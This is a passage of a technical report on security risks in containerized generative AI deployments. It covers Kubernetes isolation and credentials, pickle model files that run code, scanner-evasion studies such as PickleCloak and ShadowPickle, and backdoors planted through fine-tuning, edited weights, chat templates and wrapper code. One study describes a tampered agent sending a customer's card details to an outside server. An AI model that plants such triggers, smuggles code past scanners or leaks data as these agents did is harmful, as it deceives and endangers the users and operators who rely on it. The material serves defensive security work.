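# Security risks of machine learning pipelines, containers and microservices in generative AI deployments

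## How generative models are packaged and served in containers

Generative models produce text, images, audio or code in response to a request. The best known are large language models (LLMs), which a company can rent from a provider or run on computers it controls. Companies that run a model themselves usually build a *pipeline*, a chain of automated steps that prepares the data and the model files. They surround the finished model with *microservices*, small programs that each do one job and that other programs reach over the network. Most of these programs run in *containers*. A container is an isolated process that shares the operating-system kernel of its host machine and starts from a *container image*, a packaged file system.

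The security risks of a containerized generative AI system come partly from its ordinary software components and partly from the model, a very large file that usually comes from outside the company and that people can't review like source code. Attackers may want free use of expensive graphics processors (GPUs), the text that users type in, the model itself, or passwords and keys. Sometimes they only want a way into the rest of the company's systems.

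### From raw data to a stored model

Suppose an insurance company wants an assistant that answers its claims handlers' questions about policies. Its engineers collect old claims, policy documents and public web pages. Scripts then remove duplicates, mask customers' names and convert everything into one format. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer*, a guide for security staff, warns that each of these cleaning steps gives someone a chance to tamper with the data, and recommends recording where each dataset came from and what each step did to it.

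Training a large model from scratch would cost the insurer too much, so the engineers start from a *base model* that another organisation has trained and published. They download it from a hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where anyone can upload models. The download is a folder whose largest files hold the *weights*, the numbers that training adjusted. The folder also contains a configuration file, a tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens, the units the model processes), a chat template that lays out a conversation for the model, and sometimes Python code. Any of these files is called a *model artifact*.

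The engineers then *fine-tune* the base model by training it further on the insurer's own data. The result is either a full new set of weights or an *adapter*, a small file of adjustments that loads on top of the base model. The engineers may also *quantise* the model, storing its weights at lower precision so that it fits on cheaper hardware. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, count this conversion as a separate attack surface because researchers have built models that behave badly only after quantisation.

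The finished artifacts go to a model registry, the insurer's internal store of model versions. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on machine learning pipelines, places an approval gate at about this point, where a model must pass automated performance tests and a manual review before going into production.

### The image and the server inside it

An *inference server*, such as vLLM, SGLang, Ollama or the server in llama.cpp, loads a model's weights into GPU memory and answers requests at a network address, the *inference endpoint*. It needs Python, many libraries and CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running computations on its GPUs. Engineers bundle all of this into a container image.

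An image consists of read-only layers plus a list of them, and it is stored in a container registry, a web service from which machines download ("pull") it. *Bounded-Memory Parallel Image Pulling for Large Container Images* (Rajakumar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that each layer is named by its digest, a cryptographic hash of its bytes. The machine that pulls the layer can therefore verify that it received exactly what the image's author published. The digest does not show whether the author, or a package the author included, is trustworthy.

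NVIDIA offers a ready-made version of this arrangement called NIM (NVIDIA inference microservices). According to NVIDIA's *Architecture* page, a NIM container for language models runs two processes, vLLM and a thin proxy in front of it that handles encryption, health checks and routing. The proxy starts first and listens on port 8000. The container then detects the machine's GPUs, selects matching settings, downloads the model unless it is already cached locally, and starts vLLM on port 8001, which accepts only local connections. Once the model has loaded, the readiness check passes and requests begin to arrive. The proxy forwards requests for a fixed list of paths and returns "not found" for all others.

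Some containers load the model only after they start. NVIDIA's *Overview* describes "model-free" containers that fetch whatever model the operator names, from NVIDIA's own catalogue, Hugging Face, cloud storage or a local folder. The *Overview* presents this as an advantage because a security team can approve one such container and then deploy many models without a new review for each. This saves work, but the approval covers only the software, not the model files fetched later. Some model formats can carry code. For example, a file in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, can make the program that reads it call functions.

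### What a container isolates and what it shares

Kubernetes is the usual software for running containers on multiple machines. Each machine is a *node*, and a *cluster* is the set of nodes under one control system. A *pod* is a group of one or more containers that Kubernetes runs together on one node. The insurer's cluster has a few nodes with GPUs, and Kubernetes places the NIM pod on one of them.

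Linux kernel features separate that pod from its neighbours. Namespaces give the processes in a container their own view of files, other processes and the network, while cgroups limit how much processor time and memory they can use. According to Kubernetes' *Pods* page, the kernel throttles a container that reaches its processor limit and kills one that exceeds its memory limit. All containers on the node share this kernel, so a flaw in it, or a setting that gives a container too much access, can let an attacker break out onto the host (a *container escape*).

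A container that uses a GPU shares more with its host. CUDA code inside the container depends on the GPU driver in the host's kernel, so the container gets direct access to host devices that an ordinary web server doesn't use. Containers also share the host's memory unless someone sets limits. When Rajakumar's team pulled a 31.4 GiB image onto a machine with 7.6 GiB of memory, the download exhausted the memory and the kernel killed the daemon that manages all the containers there. This was an accident of design, not an attack, but it shows how one large job can disturb everything else on a node.

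Containers in the same pod are much less separated. They share one network address and one set of ports, can share storage, and can reach each other as if they were on the same machine. In the NIM example, NVIDIA describes port 8001 as closed to everything outside the container. But if the insurer adds a second container to the pod, say to forward logs, Kubernetes' networking rules allow that container to reach vLLM without going through the proxy.

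A pod can also reach two kinds of credential. The first is the *service-account token*, which lets programs in the pod call the API server, the cluster's control interface. Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods* states that Kubernetes assigns a default account to any pod whose author doesn't name one, and places the account's token in the pod's file system unless someone turns this off. The cluster's access policy determines what the token permits. In current versions, tokens expire and also stop working after the pod is deleted. Versions before 1.22 created long-lived tokens, which administrators can still create by hand. An inference server that only answers prompts doesn't need the token, but a scheduler that must discover which pods exist does.

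The second comes from the cloud provider. An *instance metadata service* is an address inside a cloud machine that provides configuration and temporary cloud credentials to programs running there. If the insurer's GPU node is allowed to read the storage bucket that holds the weights, the metadata service supplies the credentials for that bucket. A program inside a pod can often get them too, unless the operator blocks its access to the service.

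### The path of a prompt

A claims handler's question first reaches the *LLM gateway*, a service that routes requests from applications to one or more model providers and holds the API keys for those providers. The insurer uses one because it sends some questions to its own model and others to an outside provider. The gateway is a small program, but it is sensitive because every prompt passes through it and requests made with its keys are billed to the company.

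With a single copy of the model, the gateway forwards the question to the NIM container and the answer comes back the same way. Larger deployments split the work further, mainly to avoid wasting GPU time. Cardace's *Distributed Inference with llm-d and Kubernetes* divides answering into two phases. *Prefill* processes the whole prompt at once and is limited by computing power, whereas *decode* produces the answer one token at a time and is limited by how fast memory can deliver data. llm-d, an open-source framework for serving models across a cluster, can place the two phases in separate pods so that an operator can match the hardware to each, according to Red Hat's *What is llm-d and why do we need it*.

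Prefill produces a *KV cache*, the stored intermediate results for text the model has already processed. If the next question begins with the same long instructions, a worker that still holds this cache can skip most of the computation. An ordinary load balancer spreads requests evenly without tracking which worker holds which cache. *How llm-d routes model inference traffic on Amazon EKS* (Griffith, 2026) describes the extra component needed, an *endpoint picker* that selects a vLLM pod for each request arriving at the cluster's entry gateway. According to llm-d's *Architecture* page, a proxy accepts the request and queries the picker, which scores the pods on current load, cache contents and the operator's policies. Where prefill and decode run on separate workers, the router selects one worker for each and coordinates the transfer of the KV cache between them.

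All this generates internal traffic. In KServe, another system for serving models on Kubernetes, the vLLM pods send messages over the ZMQ messaging library so that the scheduler can track the caches, according to KServe's *LLMInferenceService Architecture Deep Dive*. Autoscalers read queue lengths to decide how many pods to run, and monitoring tools collect request times and GPU use. One question from a claims handler can set off messages among half a dozen programs, and some of those messages contain the question or data computed from it.

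### Where something from outside enters

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) sorts attackers by their access, from a user who can only send prompts to an insider who can change deployment settings. Applied to the insurer, this classification gives the following entry points.

| What enters | Who could act there | What they could gain |
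| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data: web pages, old claims, staff feedback | Anyone who can edit a source; an insider who labels data | Influence over the fine-tuned model's answers |
| Model artifacts from a hub | The publisher, or a thief with the publisher's account | Code execution on the machine that loads them; hidden behaviour in the model |
| Packages and base images | A maintainer, or an impostor who uploads a look-alike package | Code inside the image, with access to weights, prompts and the pod's credentials |
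| Requests to the gateway or inference endpoint | Any user; anyone on the internet if the endpoint is open | GPU time at the insurer's expense; code execution if the server has a suitable flaw |
| Text that the application adds to a prompt, such as a claimant's letter | Whoever wrote the letter | Instructions that the model may follow with the application's authority |
| Logins to pipeline tools and consoles | Anyone who can reach them, or who holds a stolen password | Data, stored keys, the ability to run jobs |
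| Messages between services | Someone who already controls a pod or a place on the internal network | Other users' prompts and cached results; a way into the next service |

Attackers can introduce malicious data, model artifacts and packages without breaking in, because the insurer's own engineers download them. A firewall helps protect against malicious requests and logins. Internal messages are a risk mainly after something else has gone wrong, unless the operator has accidentally exposed an internal port.

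*Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Chinese technology company Tencent, describes the typical risks as "often mundane in mechanism but severe in consequence". Its examples are an inference server without a password, which lets strangers use its GPUs and may let them copy or alter the models, and a configuration file containing provider keys that a web server exposes by mistake. Smith and Ingram argue that breaking into the software around a model is often more practical than the mathematical attacks on models that fill the academic literature. Their claim assumes that the attacker already has access to the system, which is hard to get in a well-run company but evidently not in the cases Yang's team describes.

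How far a break-in spreads depends on what the compromised pod can reach. An attacker who runs code in the insurer's NIM pod immediately gets access to the model weights and incoming prompts. If the pod also has a powerful service-account token or can query the metadata service, the attacker can reach the cluster and the cloud account, and from there perhaps the claims database.

### What differs from an ordinary web service

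Like other web services, the insurer's assistant runs in containers, installs third-party packages and accepts requests from strangers. The first difference is that a reviewer can read a web application's source code but can't tell what a model will do by reading its weights. Google points out that a base model whose origin can't be traced puts every model derived from it at risk, because someone may have trained a backdoor into it.

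The images are often, but not always, very large. Rajakumar's team read compressed sizes from registry listings and found 9.7 GiB for Amazon's vLLM image and 19.3 GiB for its SGLang image. The largest images on their list, at 48.5 GiB, are for training. In *ML in a Box*, Jebari, Ksontini and colleagues (2026) built images from open-source machine-learning projects of all kinds, and the median size was 17.25 GB for training but only 1.72 GB for serving. Only 41% of their builds succeeded, and many of the projects don't involve generative AI, so the Amazon figures are probably a better guide to the size of an image that serves an LLM on GPUs. Size matters for security because a larger image usually contains more software to patch and takes longer to replace.

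Package counts are harder to find. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) identified 482 distinct Python packages, 388 of them from outside the standard library, but this total covers many projects, not a single image.

The serving software is also young. According to CNCF's *llm-d* page, llm-d joined the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts Kubernetes, in March 2026 at the Sandbox level, the foundation's first stage. Its release notes list substantial new functions in both version 0.4 (December 2025) and version 0.5 (February 2026). *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) examined five engines, including vLLM and llama.cpp. According to *Beyond Microservices* (2026), that study collected 929 bugs, over 35% of which caused wrong output, hangs or other problems short of a crash. Most bugs are not security holes, but bugs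 that don't cause a crash are easier to miss.

A low number of published vulnerabilities is weak evidence that machine-learning packages are safe. *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* (2022) measured 15 machine-learning containers, found very few reported vulnerabilities in their machine-learning packages, and called for closer scrutiny of that code. Scrutiny has grown since, but Yang's team describes a remaining obstacle in how projects label their releases. llama.cpp uses build numbers such as b7824, and other projects ship development snapshots or a moving "latest" tag. A scanner that expects ordinary version numbers can fail on these or silently misjudge them, so the insurer may not learn that its server has a published flaw.

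## Model files that run code when they are loaded

An attacker can get into the insurer's systems through a model file before the assistant answers any questions. The engineers download a model from a hub, and the inference server opens its files. In some formats, opening a file runs any code its author put in it, with the same access as the server.

### How a pickle file calls functions

A trained model exists in memory as a set of linked Python objects. To save it, a program must *serialise* the objects, or turn them into a stream of bytes. Loading the model *deserialises* the bytes back into objects. PyTorch, the library in which researchers write most models, adopted the pickle format for this purpose in 2018, according to *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025).

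A pickle file is a small program for rebuilding an object. Python contains an interpreter for such programs, the *pickle machine*, which executes one instruction after another and keeps intermediate results on a stack, a pile from which it takes the top item first. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, describe the instructions that matter for security. Loading a tensor (a block of weights) goes roughly like this:

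1. An import instruction names a module and a function inside it. The machine imports the module and puts the function on the stack.
2. Other instructions put the function's arguments on the stack, for example the name of the file that holds the numbers.
3. A call instruction takes the function and its arguments off the stack, runs the function, and puts the result (here the tensor) back on the stack.
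4. When the program ends, the machine returns the object on top of the stack as the loaded model.

Pickle can save almost any object because a programmer who writes a Python class can choose which function and arguments go into the file. But pickle doesn't check that the function has anything to do with models. An attacker can write a file that names Python's function for running operating-system commands and supplies a command as its argument. The command runs while the file is loading, before anyone has used the model. The rest of the file can still build a working model, so the engineer may notice nothing.

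Security researchers have publicised this danger since 2011, yet pickle remains common. Kellas and colleagues examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025 and found pickle files in 44.9% of them. In 21%, pickle was the only format available.

Attackers do use model files this way. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou et al., 2024) describes MalHug, a detector that ran for three months on a copy of Hugging Face inside Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. MalHug extracts code from a model file without running it, then traces whether, for example, data read from the system is sent over a network connection. Among 705,991 models it found 91 malicious ones, 76 of them in pickle or closely related formats. Some opened a *reverse shell*, a connection from the victim's machine to the attacker's over which the attacker can type commands. Manual review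 showed that others were researchers' demonstrations that did no direct harm. The distinction isn't always clear, since one account published ten models that were labelled as research material but still connected to outside servers.

### Other files that carry code

Replacing pickle doesn't remove every way to run code, because a model repository can also contain ordinary Python. Hugging Face's Transformers library includes the code for common model architectures, so most repositories need only weights and configuration. A publisher with an unusual architecture can put Python files beside the weights, and the library downloads and runs them if the user enables the `trust_remote_code` option. A scanner that examines only pickle files would miss malicious code in these files. If an engineer sets the option permanently in a deployment script, the publisher's later changes will run too, unless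 the script also specifies the exact version of the repository. Scripts that load datasets carry the same risk at an earlier stage of the pipeline.

Chat templates are a less obvious way for a model file to run code. A template is text containing small expressions, usually written in the template language Jinja, and the server evaluates them each time it formats a conversation. Jinja has a sandboxed mode that blocks access to Python's internals. Without it, an expression can use a harmless object to reach functions that start programs. This risk applies to GGUF files, which contain no pickled objects but can include a chat template in their metadata.

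Keras, a library for building neural networks, lets an author insert an arbitrary Python function into a model as a *Lambda layer*. One of its older file formats stores the compiled function in the saved model. Zhao and colleagues found 72 uses of Lambda layers, and 15 of their 91 malicious models relied on them. The problem is narrower in TensorFlow, another such library, whose saved models may contain operations that read or write files. Ali and Case (2026) point out in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* that blocking these operations isn't practical because harmless models use them too.

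### Scanners that read the file

Most scanners use a *blocklist* of dangerous functions. ModelScan and PickleScan, two open-source examples, identify the functions that a pickle file would import, without running the file, and raise an alarm if any are on the blocklist. Kellas and colleagues tested ModelScan on 84 malicious models, nearly all of which other researchers had found on Hugging Face. It caught 75. Five of the nine it missed used functions that weren't on the blocklist, and three called a harmless-looking function that loaded further code.

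Liu and colleagues used a tool called PickleCloak to search for such gaps systematically. They tested what they found against ModelScan, PickleScan and two services that check uploads on Hugging Face.

Scanners miss some pickles because of where they are stored. The team identified 22 routes by which five widely used libraries load a pickle, such as from a compressed file, from an archive inside another archive, or from an old PyTorch format that PyTorch no longer writes but still reads. All four scanners missed 19 of the 22, even though the team had put a well-known dangerous function in the pickles. Other gaps are errors in the scanners. A slightly malformed file can make a scanner stop with an error while the model library still loads it, and seven of the nine errors of this kind let files past all four scanners.

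Keeping the blocklist complete is the harder problem, because Python's standard modules and common packages such as NumPy contain many functions that run commands or write files as part of some other job. Researchers used program analysis and a language model to search for these functions and confirmed 133 that an attacker could use. The best of the four scanners tested, Protect AI's, missed 89% of them, and the other three missed nearly all. Protect AI has since upgraded its scanner, so these figures describe the tools of 2025. A longer blocklist will catch the published functions, but every package that a model library depends on is a source of new ones.

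An *allowlist* scanner flags every function that isn't on a list of safe ones. This closes the gap in the blocklist, but it can produce many false alarms. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports that Fickling, an allowlist scanner from the company Trail of Bits, flagged 2,834 of 3,000 popular text-generation models that Hugging Face's own scanners had not flagged. Adding PyTorch's approved functions to Fickling's list reduced the number only to 2,374, because almost all the remaining models also failed its separate check on how values move through the file.

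Hugging Face's pickle scanner uses both kinds of list and shows the user the names of any functions that are on neither. Liu and colleagues predict, but have not measured, that users will stop reading these names after many harmless warnings. They also note that many of the functions an attacker could use have innocent-looking names, which could easily mislead anyone who isn't a Python security specialist.

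### Why most alarms on a hub would be false

Malicious models are rare, and this makes even a very good scanner hard to use on a whole hub. Suppose a scanner detects 99% of malicious models and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Applied to the models that Zhao and colleagues analysed, it would produce:

- 0.99 × 91 ≈ 90 true alarms
- 0.01 × 705,900 ≈ 7,060 false alarms

Only about one alarm in eighty would be for a malicious model. Excluding the roughly 133,000 repositories that contained no model files raises this to about one in sixty-five.

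The 91 malicious models are only those that MalHug found, and nobody knows how many it missed. If there were actually ten times as many, the same scanner would raise about 900 true alarms and still about 7,050 false ones.

Python's `getattr` function looks up part of an object by name. It can help an attacker reach a dangerous function, and Hugging Face labels it unsafe. MalHug's filter found 3,775 uses of it in models, but the researchers identified none as malicious.

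False alarms are mainly a burden on the hub. If the insurer downloads a dozen models a year, a scanner with a 1% false-positive rate will raise a false alarm about once in eight years, and an engineer can investigate each alarm by hand. At Fickling's rate in the test above, the engineer would have to investigate nearly every download.

### Running the file under observation

A scanner can also load the model on an isolated machine and record what happens. In *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) did this with a tool called ModelTracer. It monitors *system calls*, the requests a program makes to the operating-system kernel, and flags calls that start another program, open a network connection or change a file's permissions.

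In the test by Kellas and colleagues, ModelTracer raised no false alarms on 252 harmless models but caught only 44 of the 84 malicious ones, partly because it did not flag models that only read or wrote files. However, Ali and Case report that 84% of the models it flagged in the original study were harmless. A model library makes thousands of system calls of its own while loading a file, and a record of the calls alone doesn't show which ones the model caused.

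Ali and Case built a tool, ModelShield, to make that connection. It marks the start of each loading or inference operation, follows the operation through any threads and processes it creates, and compares the resulting system calls with 195 patterns of malicious behaviour. It also runs the model once on an artificial input, because some code runs only when the model is used.

ModelShield scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs in spring 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. One of them, which opened a reverse shell, had gone undetected for three days and was downloaded 108 times in that time. Of the 41, Fickling detected 80%, PickleScan 56% and ModelScan 29%. This comparison favours ModelShield because it includes only malicious models that ModelShield caught.

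Running a file to test it misses malicious code that does nothing harmful during the test, such as code that waits for a certain input or checks whether it is on a test machine. Pradhan and colleagues tried one sample that first looked for signs of a virtual machine, and only Fickling, which doesn't run the file, flagged it. Ali and Case accept this limit and recommend using their tool alongside scanners that read the file. The test machine also needs strong isolation because it runs hostile code.

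### Loaders that refuse unapproved functions

A scanner only produces warnings, which someone must act on. A *restricted loader* replaces the ordinary pickle machine with one that stops when a file refers to a function that is not on an approved list. PyTorch has included one, the *weights-only* loader, since version 1.13 and has used it by default since version 2.6. Its list consists mainly of functions PyTorch needs to rebuild its own tensors.

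In tests by Kellas and colleagues, the weights-only loader stopped all 84 malicious models but also refused 95 of the 252 harmless ones. That rate is high because the researchers chose libraries that define their own kinds of object. In a broader sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only in pickle format, 15.4% contained at least one file that the loader would refuse. The loader refused only 54 (1.8%) of the 3,000 text-generation models that Pradhan and colleagues studied, so a company that runs language models can leave it on with little disruption.

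People switch the loader off when it gets in the way, sometimes without the user knowing. Kellas and colleagues report that the text-processing library flair disables it inside its own loading function. Liu and colleagues found that NeMo, NVIDIA's toolkit for training and deploying models, also turned the protection off after PyTorch had made it the default. When they reported one of NeMo's unsafe loading routes, NVIDIA agreed that the problem was real but replied that it couldn't fix it "without rendering the application unusable". The company recorded the problem in a risk register, to be reviewed after a year. The insurer's engineers therefore need to check how the library on top of PyTorch loads files, as well as keeping PyTorch up to date. The setting also doesn't cover other uses of pickle, such as the pickled messages that some serving systems send between their own processes.

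PickleBall, a loader proposed by Kellas and colleagues, makes a separate list of permitted functions for each library to reduce the temptation to switch protection off. It analyses the source code of the library's model class to determine which types of object a model can contain and which functions are needed to rebuild them. The resulting policy lets a file import any of several hundred to almost two thousand names, depending on the library, but call only 61 to 64 of them. If a file imports an unlisted function, the loader substitutes an inert stand-in and raises an error only when something tries to use it. This allows many harmless models to load even though they contain unused leftovers from training.

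PickleBall stopped all 84 malicious models and loaded 201 of the 252 harmless ones (79.8%), while the weights-only loader loaded 157. Two versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models, account for 44 of the 51 harmless models PickleBall failed to load, mostly because their files name the same function in inconsistent ways. Outside YOLO, PickleBall loaded 182 of 189 harmless models. It added negligible loading time.

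The perfect score against malware deserves some caution. Existing scanners had found 82 of the 84 malicious models, so the set contains few attacks designed to get past a restricted loader. Kellas and colleagues also know of no attack that combines approved functions in a harmful way, but they don't rule one out. Five of the 16 libraries needed small manual edits before the analysis worked, which would slow adoption.

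### ShadowPickle and the approved name

The lists described so far identify functions by name. In July 2026, Pradhan and colleagues published ShadowPickle, a set of three attacks that exploit this. One of them changes the code behind an approved name.

In the *PyPI* attack, the model file calls a command-running function from a package on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The victim must install that package and switch off the weights-only loader. In the *external module* attack, the publisher puts the dangerous function in a Python file beside the model. The victim must download both files and switch off the loader. In the *overwritten module* attack, the publisher supplies a package that replaces `OrderedDict`, a standard Python class on the weights-only list, with a version that runs any text passed to it. The victim must install the package, but the attack works with the loader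 on.

The researchers inserted each attack into 1,000 text-generation models and ran the resulting 3,000 files through five open-source tools. They also tested the tools on samples from PickleCloak and MalHug. The table shows how many files each tool flagged or refused.

| Tool | Overwritten module (1,000) | PickleCloak functions (57) | MalHug samples (85) | Harmless models (3,000) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
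| PickleScan | 0 | 7 | 84 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 | 84 | 0 |
| Fickling | 1,000 | 57 | 85 | 2,834 |
| Weights-only loader | 39 | 57 | 85 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | 821 | 45 | 63 | 0 |

Pradhan and colleagues claim that ShadowPickle evades ten scanners and four hubs. In a different test, they report a 63% evasion rate for the overwritten-module attack. This rate is an average over the five tools in the table, which together made 5,000 checks on the overwritten-module files and raised 1,860 alarms. No file got past all five tools, because Fickling flagged every one, though it also flagged nearly everything else.

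The other five scanners are the ones that Hugging Face runs on uploads. The researchers tested these on only a few examples because they couldn't responsibly upload thousands of malicious files. All five missed the overwritten-module example, while Hugging Face's pickle scanner marked the other two attacks as suspicious. Nine of the ten scanners missed at least some overwritten-module files. The claim about four hubs is weaker still, because only Hugging Face scanned the uploads. The scanner on OpenCSG, a smaller hub, did not process them, and ModelScope and GitHub have no scanner for models.

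The claimed bypass of the weights-only loader works. The loader refused 39 files, but for an unrelated reason, the order of instructions in each file. After the researchers changed that order, it refused none.

This attack works only if the victim has installed the attacker's Python package, which could already run code as soon as a program imported it. Putting the command in the model file helps hide the attack, because the package then contains only an altered standard class. Model pages occasionally ask users to install packages. The researchers found a list of required packages in 31 of the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories. The insurer would be safe from this attack if its inference image contained only packages that its engineers had chosen.

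The researchers also tested a simple fix, changing the weights-only loader so that it checks whether a standard module comes from Python's own directory or the one for installed packages. The altered loader stopped all 1,000 files and refused no additional harmless models. The researchers did not test PickleBall, which also compares names. Kellas and colleagues explicitly assume that nobody has tampered with the loading library, so PickleBall probably has the same weakness.

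PickleCloak's attacks require less of the victim, who only has to load the file with the protection off, but the weights-only loader stopped all 57 samples. The MalHug samples come from real uploads, and every tool except ModelTracer caught nearly all of them. This result is less reassuring than it looks because MalHug used Fickling and ModelScan code for its first filtering step, so a malicious model that both overlooked had little chance of entering the collection. The table supports the narrower conclusion that the real malware researchers have collected is mostly crude, and that the weights-only loader protects a company that loads pickle files better than a blocklist scanner does.

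### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in September 2022 to avoid this problem. A safetensors file begins with a header that gives each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, and the rest of the file is the numbers. The format has no instructions for importing or calling functions, so loading a file does not execute code from it, and no scanner or allowlist is needed to identify dangerous functions. Kellas and colleagues report that the format has passed independent security audits.

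Safetensors protects the file that holds the weights, not the rest of the repository. Publishers who convert a model often leave the old pickle file in place for older software, and a program that loads that file loses the protection. In the survey by Kellas and colleagues, repositories that offered both formats accounted for 1.7 billion downloads a month. The publishers of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 released them in safetensors, but Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of all three that also included a pickle file of training settings. The insurer's own fine-tuning run could leave such a file behind too. An engineer can avoid both problems by copying only the safetensors weights and the necessary configuration into the model registry.

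Using safetensors does not change what `trust_remote_code` allows or how the server renders a chat template. A malformed file in a data-only format can also trigger a bug in the program that reads it, and GGUF parsers have had such bugs. The weights can be harmful too if someone has trained the model to misbehave.

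## Tampered weights, templates and data that contain no malware

Suppose the insurer's engineers copy only safetensors weights into their registry, leave `trust_remote_code` off and render chat templates in a sandbox. No model file then runs a stranger's code on their machines, but the assistant can still do harm if someone has changed how it answers. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a *trigger*, such as a particular phrase. An attacker can put one in the weights, in the text and code around them, or in the training data without adding any malware for a scanner to detect.

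### Weights that respond to a trigger

Attackers usually build a backdoor into a model's weights by fine-tuning it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used this method on the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Their training set mixed ordinary instructions with harmful questions. The example answers complied with harmful questions that ended with the trigger and refused harmful questions that didn't.

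The fine-tuned model learned both rules. It still refused harmful questions without the trigger, and it usually refused when the researchers used a similar phrase instead. Its scores on standard benchmarks were close to those of a model fine-tuned without the poisoned examples. Anyone who publishes a fine-tuned model on a hub controls its whole training set and could do the same. Adapters are also made by fine-tuning, so they can presumably carry a backdoor too, and the insurer might load one on top of a base model it had checked carefully.

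An attacker can also edit a finished model without training it. *Silent Sabotage* (Oliveira and Fiser) describes how this could work in ONNX, a common format for moving models between frameworks. An ONNX file stores the network's layers and weights openly and has no built-in check that they are unchanged. An attacker could alter some weights, add a layer that reacts to a chosen input, or remove neurons that matter for one category. Oliveira and Fiser don't measure how well such edits work. In a language model with billions of weights, fine-tuning is probably an easier way to add a precise hidden behaviour.

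### Replacing a model inside a container image

Oliveira and Fiser, who work for the security vendor Trend Micro, are mainly concerned with models stored in badly protected container registries. They scanned the public internet and found 8,817 registries that should have been private but required no password. Judging from the registries' responses to different kinds of web request, 6,259 of them (71%) would also accept uploads. They didn't try uploading anything, but an independent researcher they cite uploaded harmless images to 3,719 of 4,569 open registries, which makes their estimate plausible.

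They analysed 3,579 registries in detail and found 480 AI-related images containing 1,453 different models, almost half of them in ONNX format. The article is undated, but it compares "this year" with 2023, when the company found no AI images, so the survey probably dates from 2024. Part of the increase may come from a wider search, because the company's earlier research covered only registries hosted by cloud providers.

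Oliveira and Fiser then staged an attack in a mock-up environment. They pulled an image from an open registry, extracted its ONNX model, changed some of the model's parameters, rebuilt the image and pushed it back. The next machine to pull the image by a tag such as "latest" would get the replacement and run the altered model. Pulling the image by its digest prevents this.

Oliveira and Fiser give the example of a traffic system that suddenly flags drivers for using their phones. Some of the exposed images belonged to companies that sell face recognition and traffic inspection, but they report no real case of tampering. Their survey doesn't count generative models separately. Many containers that serve language models download the weights after starting, so an attacker would have to reach the store that holds the weights.

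### Templates around untouched weights

The chat template puts the *system prompt*, which holds the operator's standing instructions, at the start of the model's input. Chat models learn in training to give these instructions priority over a user's message, so someone who edits the template can add instructions in the most influential position without changing the weights.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, did this to GGUF files. Call the original template T, the conversation m, the trigger phrase τ and the hidden instruction π. The altered template T′ works like this:

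- T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains τ
- T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

The change adds fewer than ten lines to templates that may have hundreds. Sandboxing doesn't stop it, because the new lines only compare and join text. GGUF files are a convenient carrier because model developers usually release full-precision weights and leave volunteers to make the smaller versions that people run. In April 2026 Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files.

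The researchers gave eighteen models 500 factual questions under each of four conditions: with the original or altered template, and with or without the phrase "please answer precisely". The instruction hidden in the altered template was to give plausible but wrong answers. For example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had planned for his son, one model answered medicine instead of the priesthood. When the altered template was used with the trigger phrase, average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%, but it barely changed in the other conditions. In another test, a hidden instruction made models include a web address chosen by the attacker in about 90% of triggered answers. Success rates were similar on llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang for the three models compared across all four.

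The harm grows when a model can act through tools. In a mock web shop, an agent running on a tampered model sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server in all four triggered trials, then completed the purchase as normal. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, the hidden instruction succeeded 61% and 69% of the time with two models but only 19% with a third, which often ran out of tokens while reasoning. On a different benchmark, one defence cut the success rate for one model from 83% to 36%, but it also stopped the agent from completing any legitimate task. Fogel and colleagues' claim that the attack bypassed every defence they tested is therefore slightly too strong.

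Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use a simpler design in *BadTemplate*. Their template adds the same rule to the system prompt of every request, telling the model to give a chosen answer whenever it sees the trigger. They report success rates of up to 100% on text classification. An engineer who prints the final prompt for any request would see this rule, whereas the instruction in Fogel and colleagues' design appears only in triggered requests.

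Hugging Face's scanners flagged neither team's files. Wang and colleagues also asked a language model to judge whether templates were malicious, and it detected only a small fraction of the malicious ones. Comparing the template line by line with the original developer's published version works better, because the added lines stand out. Fogel and colleagues think this is impractical at scale, since many companies customise their templates for good reasons. Their objection applies to a hub with thousands of templates, but the insurer's engineers could easily read the differences in a dozen.

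### An attack split between a wrapper and its settings

Most applications also have their own code around the inference server. A *wrapper* builds the prompt and tidies the answer before the user sees it, and a metadata file stores the wrapper's settings. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, studied an attack that needs both files. In their threat model, the attacker publishes a modified demo application, notebook or wrapper package on a site such as Hugging Face or GitHub, and a developer copies it. The attacker can't change the weights or inference server or run arbitrary code, and can do only what the wrapper already does.

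The attack has these steps:

1. The attacker hides a short, invisible marker in the wrapper.
2. The attacker computes two hashes and stores them in the metadata. One is a hash of the marker that requires a secret key. The other is a hash of the wrapper's text, ignoring comments and extra spaces.
3. Whenever the model answers, the wrapper recomputes both hashes. If both match, it changes the answer. Otherwise it passes the answer on untouched.

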